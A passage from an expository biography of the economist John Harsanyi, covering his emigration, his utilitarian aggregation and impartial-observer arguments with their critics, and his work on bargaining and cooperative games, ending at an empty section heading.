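# John C. Harsanyi: from Budapest to Berkeley and the 1994 Nobel Prize

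## How did Harsanyi get from Budapest to Berkeley?

John Charles Harsanyi (1920–2000) was a Hungarian-born economist and philosopher who spent most of his career at the University of California, Berkeley. Economists know him chiefly for his work in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on others' choices as well as their own. He showed how to analyse games whose players lack information about one another, and in 1994 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and Reinhard Selten. Philosophers know him better for two arguments from the 1950s, meant to show that a rational and impartial person will judge societies as a utilitarian does, by the total or average well-being of their members.

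Harsanyi took his first economics course at thirty, when he already had a diploma in pharmacy and a doctorate in philosophy and was working in factories during the day.

### Budapest

Harsanyi was the only child of a pharmacist. His parents, who had converted from Judaism to Catholicism, chose the Lutheran Gymnasium in Budapest for him. Its former pupils included the physicist Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann, the mathematician who later helped to found game theory. In *Autobiography* (1995), Harsanyi recalled being very happy there. In 1937, the year he graduated, he won first prize in mathematics in the national competition for high-school students.

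Harsanyi wanted to study mathematics and philosophy, but his father had other plans, and accounts differ on what came next. Kenneth Arrow, whom Harsanyi later went to Stanford to work with, wrote in the memoir *John C. Harsanyi* (2001) that Harsanyi spent two years in France studying leather chemistry at Grenoble. According to *Harsanyi, John Charles*, the economist John Weymark's entry for the *New Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, Harsanyi worked in the family pharmacy for two years and left for France only in 1939, intending to enrol in chemical engineering at Lyons. He took a summer course in French at Grenoble, but then war broke out and his parents called him home. Weymark's version is more convincing because it accounts for the whole period between school and the war and explains how Grenoble came into the story.

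Back in Budapest he studied pharmacy at the university, less because of the family business than because pharmacy students could defer military service, which for a man of Jewish origin meant a forced-labour unit. Harsanyi gave this reason himself in a passage of his autobiography that Econlib's *John C. Harsanyi* quotes. The date of his diploma is uncertain. Weymark gives 1944, while other accounts give 1942. Arrow reports that after pharmacy Harsanyi began a doctorate in botany, with little interest in the subject and mainly to stay out of the army, and that the authorities conscripted him anyway in May 1944. A diploma earned that year would leave hardly any time for the botany, but the Nobel Foundation's *John C. Harsanyi* says the war interrupted his pharmacology studies in 1944, so 1942 is only somewhat more likely.

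The German occupation of Hungary in March 1944 ended Harsanyi's deferment, and he spent about seven months doing forced labour in and around Budapest. When the Nazis moved to deport his unit, he escaped from the railway station and hid in a Jesuit monastery until Soviet troops arrived in January 1945.

After the war he studied theology in a Dominican seminary while doing graduate work at the University of Budapest. He began in mathematics, then switched to philosophy, with minors in sociology and psychology, and received his doctorate in 1947 for a dissertation on the logical structure of errors in philosophical arguments. Half a century later, he summarized it for the economists d'Aspremont and Hammond (2001), who interviewed him in *John C. Harsanyi*: a philosopher has a valid insight into some general principle but takes it much too far, and so makes a serious error. He added that this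 was not a very deep observation and that he had found little use for it since.

His essay from the same year, published in English as *The Logical Structure of Philosophical Errors* (2007), opens with a puzzle that makes the project sound better than he allowed. A wrong date in history or a slip in a calculation stops doing harm once exposed, at least among people who know the field. He thought philosophical errors were peculiar and wanted to know what sort of mistake they were.

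The university's Institute of Sociology employed him for the academic year 1947–48. He was openly anti-Marxist while the Communists were taking control of Hungary, and he had to resign in June 1948. For the next two years he ran the family pharmacy, which he now partly owned. By April 1950 the government was about to confiscate the pharmacy.

### Sydney

He crossed into Austria that month with Anne Klauber, a former student whom he later married, and her parents. Their guide took a roundabout route to avoid capture, and the crossing lasted three days. Border guards caught the guide on his next trip, and he went to prison. Some biographers attribute Harsanyi's flight to his politics and others to the threat to the pharmacy, but the two explanations are compatible. He had lost his university job because of his opinions, and confiscation of the pharmacy would have taken his only other living.

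The family chose Australia partly because the United States admitted Hungarians under a quota, which according to Arrow was full for years ahead. They waited seven months in Austria for an Australian permit and reached Sydney in the last days of 1950.

Australia did not recognise his Hungarian degrees. By day he worked in a long series of factory and clerical jobs. None lasted long, which he attributed to his "lack of manual skills", a phrase quoted in the University of Sydney's *Dr John Charles Harsanyi*, the citation for an honorary degree in 1995. In March 1951 he enrolled in evening classes at the university. He had meant to continue with sociology, but the Sydney sociologists' interests were remote from his, and the elegance of economic theory attracted him. He gave this explanation in his autobiography, and *The Nobel Prize* (2009), an online profile, repeats it. Selten, his later collaborator,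 thought that job prospects also influenced the choice.

The university would not accept his degrees, but it gave him generous credit for the work behind them. He skipped the first two years of a four-year course, and he told d'Aspremont and Hammond that he never learned some parts of economics as a result. He finished the coursework in 1952 and received a master's degree late in 1953 for a thesis on inventions and economic growth.

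His reading during those three years in Sydney mattered more than his thesis, because he came across two bodies of work whose tools he used in nearly everything he did afterwards.

The first was a theory of choice under risk. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They started from a few axioms about a person choosing among gambles:

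- The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- Given a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one for certain.
- Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery ticket that may yield A to an otherwise identical ticket that may yield B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies such axioms behaves as if they assigned a number to each outcome and chose the gamble with the highest average, weighted by probability. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the weighted average is the gamble's expected utility. If outcome *x*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ and utility *u*(*x*ᵢ), the expected utility is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + ….

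To measure a person's utility for prizes of $0, $40 and $100, we can assign 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best. We then ask what chance of winning $100, with nothing otherwise, the person would find exactly as good as a sure $40. If the answer is one half, the utility of $40 is 0.5. The person therefore prefers a 60 per cent chance of $100, which has an expected utility of 0.6, to the sure $40. But they prefer the $40 to a 45 per cent chance, which has an expected utility of 0.45, even though that gamble pays $45 on average.

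The zero and the unit of a person's utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of that person's choices. Two people's utilities therefore have no common unit, and the theory alone gives no way to tell whether one person gains more from something than another loses.

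Harsanyi met this theory in a 1948 article by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who used it to study how people take risks. In a footnote, they said that the quantity a person maximises when gambling need not have any special importance for public policy. Harsanyi disagreed and, while still a student, wrote a reply of about two pages. It appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1953 and was the first step in his case for utilitarianism.

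The second discovery was a group of four papers by the young American mathematician John Nash, published between 1950 and 1953, which Harsanyi found in the university library. They cover both branches of game theory, cooperative and non-cooperative. Players can make binding agreements in a cooperative game but not in a non-cooperative one, where any understanding lasts only as long as each player finds it worth keeping.

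Two shops selling the same goods illustrate both. Each sets either a high or a low price. The table shows their weekly profits, with the first shop's profit listed first.

| | Second shop: high | Second shop: low |
|---|---|---|
| **First shop: high** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **First shop: low** | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the shops could sign an enforceable contract, they would both do well to agree on the high price and earn 10 each. Without a contract, the agreement fails because either shop can raise its profit from 10 to 12 by cutting its price while the other keeps the high price. Only when both charge the low price does neither have a reason to change, since a shop that raised its price alone would drop from 5 to 2. A set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone is a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, as this example shows, and a game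 can have more than one. For example, everybody driving on the left is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching to the right alone, and so is everybody driving on the right.

Two of Nash's papers dealt with equilibrium and two with bargaining, and the bargaining papers caught Harsanyi's attention first. A few months earlier, he had learned in his courses that economics has no unique answer to a bargaining problem. If a seller will take no less than $300 for a table and a buyer will pay no more than $400, any price in between will suit them both, but the textbook theory of the time couldn't predict which price they would agree on. Harsanyi set about extending the answer Nash had given.

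Early in 1954 the University of Queensland, in Brisbane, appointed Harsanyi a lecturer, mainly responsible for correspondence courses. He liked his colleagues, and in the interview he remembered two by name, Austin Holmes and Ron Lane, both interested in public finance. He said he had not gained much from them professionally because his interests were different. By the end of 1955 he had nonetheless published four papers on economic theory, including the second of his two on the foundations of utilitarianism.

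### Stanford, and who supervised the thesis

In 1956 a one-year Rockefeller fellowship took Harsanyi to Stanford University in California to work with Arrow. He told his interviewers, d'Aspremont and Hammond, that he went because he had read a semi-popular article in which Arrow made game theory look so interesting that Harsanyi mistook this sideline for Arrow's main line of research. When they asked Arrow about the article, he thought it must have been a 1951 survey of mathematical models in the social sciences, only one section of which is about games.

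Arrow had more or less assumed that Harsanyi was a strong mathematician who needed to learn some economic theory. He recalled soon finding that Stanford could teach Harsanyi little theory, and that Harsanyi had already worked out the ideas for his dissertation, on cooperative games with any number of players. Eventually Arrow asked him why he was bothering to take a PhD when neither Arrow nor the department could add much. Harsanyi replied that he needed the degree to get on in academic life.

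Most accounts name Arrow as Harsanyi's supervisor, including Weymark's and that of RePEc Genealogy, an online record of who advised which economist. By Arrow's own account, he was on leave for the two years that Harsanyi was at Stanford and was therefore, "strictly speaking, not his official thesis supervisor". They often discussed the work, though, and Arrow thought that he had learned more from those talks than Harsanyi had. The historian of economics Philippe Fontaine names another member of the department, Hendrik Houthakker, as the supervisor.

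Arrow's testimony deserves the most weight, because he was there and was declining credit that nearly everyone else had given him. Fontaine's answer is consistent with it, since someone not on leave had to take formal charge of the thesis. Houthakker's role was probably only formal. When interviewers asked Harsanyi in 1996 who apart from Arrow had influenced him at Queensland or Stanford, the only person from Stanford he named was Herbert Scarf, who had given a short course on game theory there. It is therefore fair to call Harsanyi a student of Arrow's, as long as this isn't taken to mean that Arrow was his official thesis supervisor.

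Harsanyi's thesis probably dates from 1958 and his PhD from 1959, so 1959 is the better year to give for the degree. d'Aspremont and Hammond list the thesis under 1958, as does RePEc Genealogy, whereas Weymark and the University of Sydney put the doctorate in 1959. Weymark adds that Harsanyi had moved back to Australia a few months before he received it.

### Canberra, Detroit and Berkeley

His visa allowed him one year in the United States beyond the fellowship. He spent a semester of that year at Yale's Cowles Foundation, a centre for mathematical economics, and then went back to Stanford as a visiting assistant professor. In 1958 his visa required him to return to Australia. He spent another short period in Queensland, according to Arrow, and then took a research post at the Australian National University in Canberra.

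The job in Canberra ranked well above teaching by correspondence, but he was lonelier in it. His colleagues had no interest in game theory, and Weymark gives this isolation as his reason for leaving. He kept publishing, though few of his readers were in Australia. A long paper from his thesis came out in 1959 in a Princeton volume on the theory of games. He also published philosophy, with an article on ethics in *Mind* in 1958 and one in *Philosophy* in 1960 on Karl Popper's account of how scientists choose between hypotheses.

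By 1961 he was free to return to the United States. Arrow and James Tobin, a Yale economist and later a Nobel laureate, helped him get a full professorship of economics at Wayne State University in Detroit, according to *The Nobel Prize*. He had gone to Sydney a decade earlier because of the American quota. Now he settled in the United States for good, although he did not become a citizen until 1990. He stayed in Detroit until 1963, and while there he began to turn from cooperative games to non-cooperative ones. In 1962 he published a paper on bargaining with an opponent whose utilities one does not know, a first attempt at the problem that later made him famous.

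Harsanyi moved to Berkeley in 1964. Arrow writes that the business school offered him a professorship that year, but according to Weymark and *The Nobel Prize*, he came as a visiting professor and took a permanent chair in business administration in 1965. The 1965 date is better supported because two accounts agree on it and they are more specific. The economics department gave him a secondary appointment in 1966, and he stayed at Berkeley until he retired.

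## What did his welfare economics show about utilitarianism?

Harsanyi's first publication, in 1953, replied to a footnote in which Friedman and Savage denied that the utilities that explain gambling need matter for public policy. They were criticizing the economist William Vickrey, who had used those utilities in 1945 to judge distributions of income. Harsanyi had not read Vickrey, but his reply defended much the same idea. He told d'Aspremont and Hammond that Arrow pointed out the resemblance after Harsanyi arrived at Stanford.

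Most economists of the time would have sided with Friedman and Savage. Since the 1930s they had treated utility numbers as only a record of a person's ranking, which makes a utilitarian sum meaningless. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2007), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, show why with two people. Antoinette prefers x to y, and Bernard prefers y to x. If her utilities for x and y are 2 and 0 and his are 1 and 2, x has the higher total, 3 to 2. But 1 and 5 would represent Bernard's ranking equally well, and then y has the higher total, 5 to 3. Harsanyi built his case on the fact that only the zero and the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale are arbitrary.

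### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, imagined someone who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire, whereas socialism would probably make him a badly paid official. The preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. It would become one if he chose between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either. The argument then goes as follows:

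1. An observer compares societies of *n* people and supposes that he has the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of them.
2. He imagines taking on each person's tastes along with their circumstances. If Ann loves apples, being Ann with an apple is a good outcome for him, however much he dislikes apples himself.
3. Each society is now a lottery to him, and the lives in it are the prizes.
4. If he satisfies the axioms of rational choice, he prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*.

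That quantity is the average utility of the society's members, so the observer is a utilitarian. Suppose he must choose between two policies for a society of two:

| | First person | Second person | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Policy B** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

He picks A because an even chance of 9 or 1 has an expected utility of 5. The philosopher John Rawls later proposed that people in a similar position should look only at the worst that could happen to them. Under this rule, known as maximin, they would pick B.

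When the number of people is fixed, the choice that maximizes average utility also maximizes total utility. The two goals can conflict in decisions about population, because adding people can raise the total while lowering the average. Harsanyi thought that maximizing the average gave far better results in those decisions.

The 1953 paper sketches all this only "in a few lines", as Mongin and Pivato (2018) put it in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, and it omits the second step. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) trace that step to a 1955 footnote and find the first precise statement only in a 1977 book. The omission is serious because an observer who kept his own tastes while imagining himself in other people's lives would be averaging his own likes and dislikes, and the result might have little to do with how well the people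 themselves were doing.

### The aggregation theorem

By 1955 Harsanyi was lecturing in Brisbane and had a second argument, which needs no imaginary observer. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considered lotteries whose prizes are outcomes for a whole society, and made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so that a utility function *u*ᵢ represents them.
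- The social preferences satisfy the same axioms, so that a function *W* represents them. Harsanyi took these to be the moral preferences of some actual person.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them too.

He proved that social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. With the zero points suitably chosen, there are fixed numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ such that

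*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ.

The sum follows from the way expected utility treats mixtures, although none of the assumptions involves adding one person's utility to another's. If two lotteries give each person the same utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too, and *W* has the same value for both. Social utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two lotteries is held. Each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and social utility is also halfway between its two values. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. So *W* turns every mixture of utility lists into the same mixture of social utilities, and a function that does this must be linear.

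A two-person example shows how this works. Ann and Bob each start with utility zero, where social utility is also zero. A benefit worth 1 to Ann alone has social utility *a*₁, and a benefit worth 1 to Bob alone has social utility *a*₂. The social utility of giving both benefits follows from comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both benefits and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings Ann's benefit and tails brings Bob's. Each person has an even chance of gaining 1 in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and society must be too. The first toss is worth half the social utility of giving both benefits, and the second is worth half of *a*₁ + *a*₂. Giving both benefits therefore has social utility *a*₁ + *a*₂.

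The third assumption doesn't require the weights to be positive. A society that counted Bob's gains as losses could still satisfy it, since it would be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone was. To ensure that all the weights are positive, we need a stronger assumption, that society prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone finds it at least as good and somebody finds it better.

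The sizes of the weights are harder to fix. They are unique, up to a common multiple, if each person has a preference between some two lotteries that leave everyone else indifferent. Harsanyi's proof relied on such a condition without stating it. The philosopher Michael Resnik noticed the gap in 1983, and Harsanyi filled it in 1992. But even unique weights depend on the units we use to measure each person's utility. If we halve all of Bob's numbers, his weight doubles and society's ranking stays the same. The theorem alone therefore can't establish that everyone counts equally. Harsanyi also needed a common unit for different people's gains and a principle of impartiality.

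### Comparing one person's gain with another's

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a dictionary entry by Harsanyi (2008), uses an example to show how ordinary it is to compare different people's utilities. Someone with a ticket to a Mozart concert who cannot attend would probably ask which friend would enjoy it most. A utilitarian needs to compare gains in this way, but need not know which friend is happier overall. A follower of maximin who works with utilities needs to compare overall happiness instead of gains.

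Harsanyi thought we make these comparisons through empathy. To judge how well off someone is, I ask how well off I would be in that person's place, with their tastes and values. To compare two people, I compare how well off I would be as each of them.

But two observers might put themselves in Bob's place and come back with different answers. Harsanyi therefore added a claim about causes. People's tastes differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If *R*ᵢ lists everything of this sort about person *i*, and *A*ᵢ describes that person's resources and circumstances, then

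*U*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) = *V*(*A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ),

where *V* stands for psychological laws that are the same for everybody. On this view a comparison of utilities is a factual claim. We know *V* only roughly, and Harsanyi expected us to go wrong most often about people from cultures far from our own. He also conceded that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art enjoyed it deeply or were deceiving themselves. But he insisted that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He agreed with his interviewers that this account resembles the common prior in his game theory, a single starting point for all players' beliefs, since both explain differences between people by differences in what has happened to them.

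Better psychology wouldn't solve one problem with the causal account. Choices don't determine the unit of each person's utility scale, so a law that doubled the utilities of everyone brought up in Brisbane would predict exactly the same choices as one that did not. To prefer one law to the other, Harsanyi has to treat utility as a real amount of satisfaction and choices only as evidence of it. In 1955 he also had a weaker fallback position. Statisticians had shown that a rational person must act as if he assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even with little evidence for them, and Harsanyi argued that a rational and impartial person must likewise act as if he compared different people's utilities. This position is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish which comparisons are correct.

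The historian Fontaine thinks that emigration shaped this view of interpersonal comparisons. Harsanyi had moved from Budapest to Sydney, which gave him good reason to wonder how life looks to someone with different tastes, and one of his early papers was about people whose own tastes change. In a long correspondence about that paper, the editor, Ursula Hicks, objected that comparing a person's utility before and after such a change amounts to comparing two people. Yet when interviewers asked what had drawn him to the subject, Harsanyi named the footnote by Friedman and Savage and didn't mention emigrating. The evidence makes it plausible that emigration drew him to the problem, but doesn't show that it gave him the solution.

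### Diamond's objection: fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticized the assumption that society's preferences should satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, so that giving it to either would be equally good. The axioms imply that tossing a coin is only as good as giving the dose to Ann, because a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

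Harsanyi answered in the 1970s with a story about a society whose old custom is to exchange babies at random, so that every child grows up in a different family. By 1996 he no longer remembered the details of the argument. He presumably meant that birth is already a lottery, and that a second draw would not make the gap between rich and poor families any more just. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a lottery can excuse any inequality, but a weaker one in the hospital case, where somebody must go without and the only question is how to choose.

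A better defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is a different outcome for Bob from being passed over without one, and if being passed over is worse for him, the axioms allow society to prefer the toss. This defence requires counting fairness as part of Bob's good.

Harsanyi also had an argument that doesn't involve lotteries. In his 1955 paper, he endorsed a theorem by the economist Marcus Fleming. It starts from the principle that when a choice affects only two people, everyone else's situation makes no difference to which option is better, and derives that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi later wrote that his case for utilitarianism would fail only if all three theorems did.

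### Sen's objection: utility and well-being

Amartya Sen published a more damaging objection in 1976. He accepted the mathematics but asked why the utilities in it should measure how well off people are. These utilities predict a person's choices among gambles, but the person's well-being might be measured by different numbers, which rank outcomes in the same order but space them differently.

Suppose that the numbers in the table, 9 and 1 for policy A and 4 and 4 for policy B, are now amounts of well-being, and that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. The policies tie, because A has a total utility of 3 + 1 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 = 4. If utility is the cube root instead, B has the higher total, about 3.17 to 3.08. In both cases society still maximises a sum of utilities, as the theorem requires, but it no longer maximises total well-being. It gives extra weight to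 gains by the worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism.

Harsanyi replied that the gambling utilities do measure strength of preference. If moving from *A* to *A*′ would raise my utility more than moving from *B* to *B*′, then I prefer an even chance of *A*′ or *B* to an even chance of *B*′ or *A*, so my choices reflect the size of the gain. But a cautious person might choose as they do because they dislike risking their well-being, and we cannot separate that motive from the size of the gain by looking at the choices alone. Fleurbaey and colleagues think that Harsanyi misread Sen when replying to him in 1977.

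Weymark writes in *Harsanyi, John Charles* that his 1991 examination of the dispute endorsed Sen's critique but showed that Harsanyi could still reach utilitarian conclusions by adding ideas from outside the theorems that appear elsewhere in his writings. The philosopher John Broome called the missing premise Bernoulli's hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. Broome admitted that this looks implausible at first, because it makes a sure, moderately good life no better than an even chance of doubling its well-being or losing it all. He suggested that we may have no clear idea of amounts of well-being before we think about risk, in which case we are free to define them so that the hypothesis is true.

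In recent work, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that, without that premise, the theorem links the right attitude to risk in one life to the right attitude to inequality between lives. If people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, utilitarianism follows, and if they should be averse to those risks, prioritarianism follows.

Dietrich (2022) goes further in *Welfare vs. Utility*, revised in February 2026, and proposes another measure of welfare. He assumes only that a person's attitude to welfare risk is constant. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good to someone as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. When welfare is measured this way, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. Dietrich also shows that the utilitarian reading implicitly makes society neutral to welfare risk, whatever its members' attitudes, and he proposes that society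 adopt their average attitude instead. Constancy is a substantial assumption, so his measure doesn't refute Harsanyi's. But it does refute the defence that gambling utility is the only measure of welfare we can get from people's rankings of gambles. Harsanyi's theorem is still a strong argument for adding up some quantity across people, but a much weaker argument that this quantity should be well-being.

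### Rawls's objection: gambling with a whole life

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made the imaginary choice famous. Its parties choose principles for their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in it. Rawls had hinted at the idea in 1957, four years after Harsanyi's paper. Unlike Harsanyi, he concluded that society should secure equal liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the best prospects for its worst-off group, measured by goods such as income and rights rather than utility. He did not let the parties use probabilities, and he thought that Harsanyi's observer was gambling with the basic institutions under which everyone would have to live.

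Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Under maximin only the worst case counts, so giving two people 4 each is better than giving one 3.9 and the other 100. Anyone who applied it in daily life would never cross a road, because they might be hit by a car.

Harsanyi was right to reject maximin as a general rule for decisions, but Rawls was recommending it for one exceptional choice. Harsanyi has the stronger argument about probabilities. Rawls objected that the parties have no evidence for treating every position as equally likely, but Harsanyi assumes equal chances in order to give each person the same consideration, not to estimate likelihoods.

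Harsanyi's quarrel with Rawls continued beyond their dispute over decision theory. In his paper for a June 1996 conference at Caen honouring both men, he attacked Rawls's habit of giving one value absolute priority over another. He warned that giving such priority to the worst off could require redistribution extreme enough to cause a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that economists have often used maximin to design income taxes without extreme results, because taxing the rich too heavily discourages them from earning and leaves less to redistribute. Harsanyi also objected to Rawls's view that people deserve no reward for talents or character they owe to luck. He thought developing a good character and using it well was the clearest case of something that earns moral credit.

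In 1996, interviewers asked Harsanyi whether his disagreement with Rawls would mostly disappear if Rawls gave up maximin for expected utility. He said it would not, because maximin was only "a technical mistake" and he objected much more to Rawls's basic moral views. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that neither side wins outright, because the choice of a decision rule for the original position depends on which moral ideal it is meant to represent. Harsanyi's answer supports that conclusion.

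### Rules and acts

Critics have long complained that utilitarians would break a promise or violate a right whenever this did slightly more good. Harsanyi accepted this complaint against act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own effects on social utility, but he was a rule utilitarian. In his view, the right act follows the best rule for situations of that kind, which is the rule that would produce the most social utility if everybody followed it. He credited the idea to the Oxford economist Roy Harrod. He argued that a society is better off when its members respect rights and keep promises except in extreme emergencies, because people can then rely on one another.

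In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi used voting to argue, against some philosophers, that act and rule utilitarianism can recommend different conduct even when the benefits of trust are left out. One of his examples, from a 1980 paper, has 1,000 voters who all favour a very desirable measure that will pass only if they all vote. He concluded that rule utilitarians would vote and act utilitarians would stay at home.

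The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* questions that conclusion, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the measure is worth 100 units to each voter, or 100,000 in all, and voting is 1 unit of trouble for each person. An act utilitarian's vote matters only if the other 999 all turn out. If she thinks each of them will vote with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the rest, the chance of a full turnout is about 1 in 23,000. Her vote is then worth about 4 units in expectation, so she should vote. At 98 per cent it is worth less than a thousandth of a unit, so she should stay at home. Whether act utilitarians pass the measure therefore depends on how confident they are that the others will vote. Harsanyi's conclusion is too strong, but he was right that the two views differ, because rule utilitarians who know that they share the view will all adopt the rule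 of voting, and the measure will pass whether or not they would otherwise have expected a high turnout.

Real societies also contain people who follow another moral code, or none. Harsanyi acknowledged this in the 1996 interview, saying that nobody can predict how much good a code will do without estimating how many people of each sort there are.

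## How did he change the theory of bargaining and of games?

Harsanyi's moral theory is about what an impartial person would choose, but in game theory he studied people who pursue their own interests. He began by asking what price a buyer and a seller will settle on, a question his courses in Sydney had left open.

### Two routes to one bargain

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), gave a definite answer without describing any haggling. He set four conditions for a reasonable settlement:

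- It does not depend on the zero or the unit of either person's utility scale.
- No other possible settlement would make one person better off without hurting the other.
- It stays the same if the bargainers lose options that they would not have chosen anyway.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under this rule, the bargainers choose the settlement that maximises the product of their gains in utility, measured from what each would get if the talks failed.

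In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described bargaining as a series of concessions, each made by whichever side is less willing to risk a breakdown. Harsanyi restated this theory in terms of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility in a 1956 paper, *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, and proved that the process ends at Nash's settlement.

Suppose a breakdown is worth zero to both A and B. A's proposal would give them utilities *a*₁ and *b*₁, and B's would give them *a*₂ and *b*₂. Each prefers their own proposal. A can accept B's proposal and get *a*₂ for certain, or insist on his own and run a risk *r* of breakdown, which gives him an expected utility of (1 − *r*)*a*₁. The greatest risk A would accept is therefore (*a*₁ − *a*₂)/*a*₁. By the same reasoning, B's limit is (*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*b*₂.

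Under Zeuthen's rule, A concedes if his limit is lower than B's. Rearranging the two fractions shows that this happens exactly when *a*₁*b*₁ is less than *a*₂*b*₂. So the person whose proposal has the smaller product concedes until their proposal has the larger one. As long as the concessions don't become vanishingly small, the products keep rising until they reach the maximum, which is Nash's settlement.

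Suppose A and B can divide $100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. A values *x* dollars at *x*. B values the remainder at its square root, so a sure $25 is as good to B as an even chance of the whole $100. The bargaining might begin like this:

| A demands | B offers A | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $50 | 44% | 55% | A |
| $80 | $50 | 38% | 37% | B |
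| $80 | $60 | 25% | 29% | A |
| $70 | $60 | 14% | 13% | B |

They are approaching the value of *x* that maximises *x*√(100 − *x*). Calculus gives 2(100 − *x*) = *x*, so A gets about $67 and B about $33. If B had valued money as A does, they would have split it equally, so B's caution costs B about $17.

None of this requires comparing A's utility with B's. If we multiply all of B's utilities by ten, every product is ten times larger, but the same settlement still has the largest product, and B's risk limits don't change. Harsanyi therefore didn't need the common unit of utility that his utilitarianism requires.

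Zeuthen's rule is less convincing than the algebra. The limits measure the risk each person would tolerate, not the risk each one faces. A might have the lower limit and still hold out because he expects B to give in first. To derive the rule from rational choice, Harsanyi assumed that both sides follow the same rules of behaviour. His proof is good support for Nash's solution when both bargainers fit that assumption, but it doesn't cover cases where one of them has a reputation for stubbornness.

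In the same paper, Harsanyi reviewed a rival theory by the economist J. R. Hicks and thought it much weaker than Zeuthen's. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, found that judgment understandable.

The 1956 paper also shows that a threat strengthens a bargainer's position only if carrying it out would increase the opponent's loss from conflict by a larger proportion than the bargainer's own. Suppose A would lose 10 units of utility in a conflict and B would lose 20. A threat that raised these losses to 12 and 30 would help A, because his loss would rise by 20 per cent and B's by 50. A threat that raised them to 15 and 26 would weaken A's position, because his loss would rise by 50 per cent and B's by only 30. Harsanyi recalled this result in a Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

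### Coalitions and power

Harsanyi next tried to extend Nash's solution to any number of people. He told d'Aspremont and Hammond that he had sent the result to the *American Economic Review*, which replied that the paper looked interesting but that Lloyd Shapley had developed the same solution a few years earlier.

A player's Shapley value is the amount that player adds on joining a group, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Suppose the owner of a machine can earn $60 with the help of either of two operators, but no more with both. The owner adds $60 unless she joins first, so her share is two thirds of $60, or $40. An operator adds $60 only by joining second, right after the owner. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each operator's share is $10.

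Shapley had assumed that players could transfer utility to one another, as they could if everyone valued money in the same way. In his Stanford thesis, Harsanyi extended Shapley's solution to games where they can't. Each coalition bargains with everyone outside it, and both sides announce what they will do if the talks fail. As Arrow explains, each side picks its threat to make the difference between the two sides' payoffs as favourable to itself as possible. These contests set the fallback positions for bargaining in larger groups, up to the group of all the players. With only two players, the result is Nash's solution for bargaining with threats. In 2001, Arrow still counted the analysis among the major tools of cooperative game theory, although the field had no solution that everyone accepted.

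Harsanyi thought that many game theorists misunderstood Nash's and Shapley's solutions by reading them as accounts of fair division, and said that one should distinguish "might" from "right". A good bargaining model predicts what people will settle for given their relative power, and he saw no moral reason why the weak should make large concessions to the strong. He criticised the philosopher David Gauthier for basing morality on bargaining. The $100 example supports Harsanyi's view, because B gets the smaller share for being more afraid of ending up with nothing, and poor people often have the most reason for that fear.

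### Beliefs about beliefs

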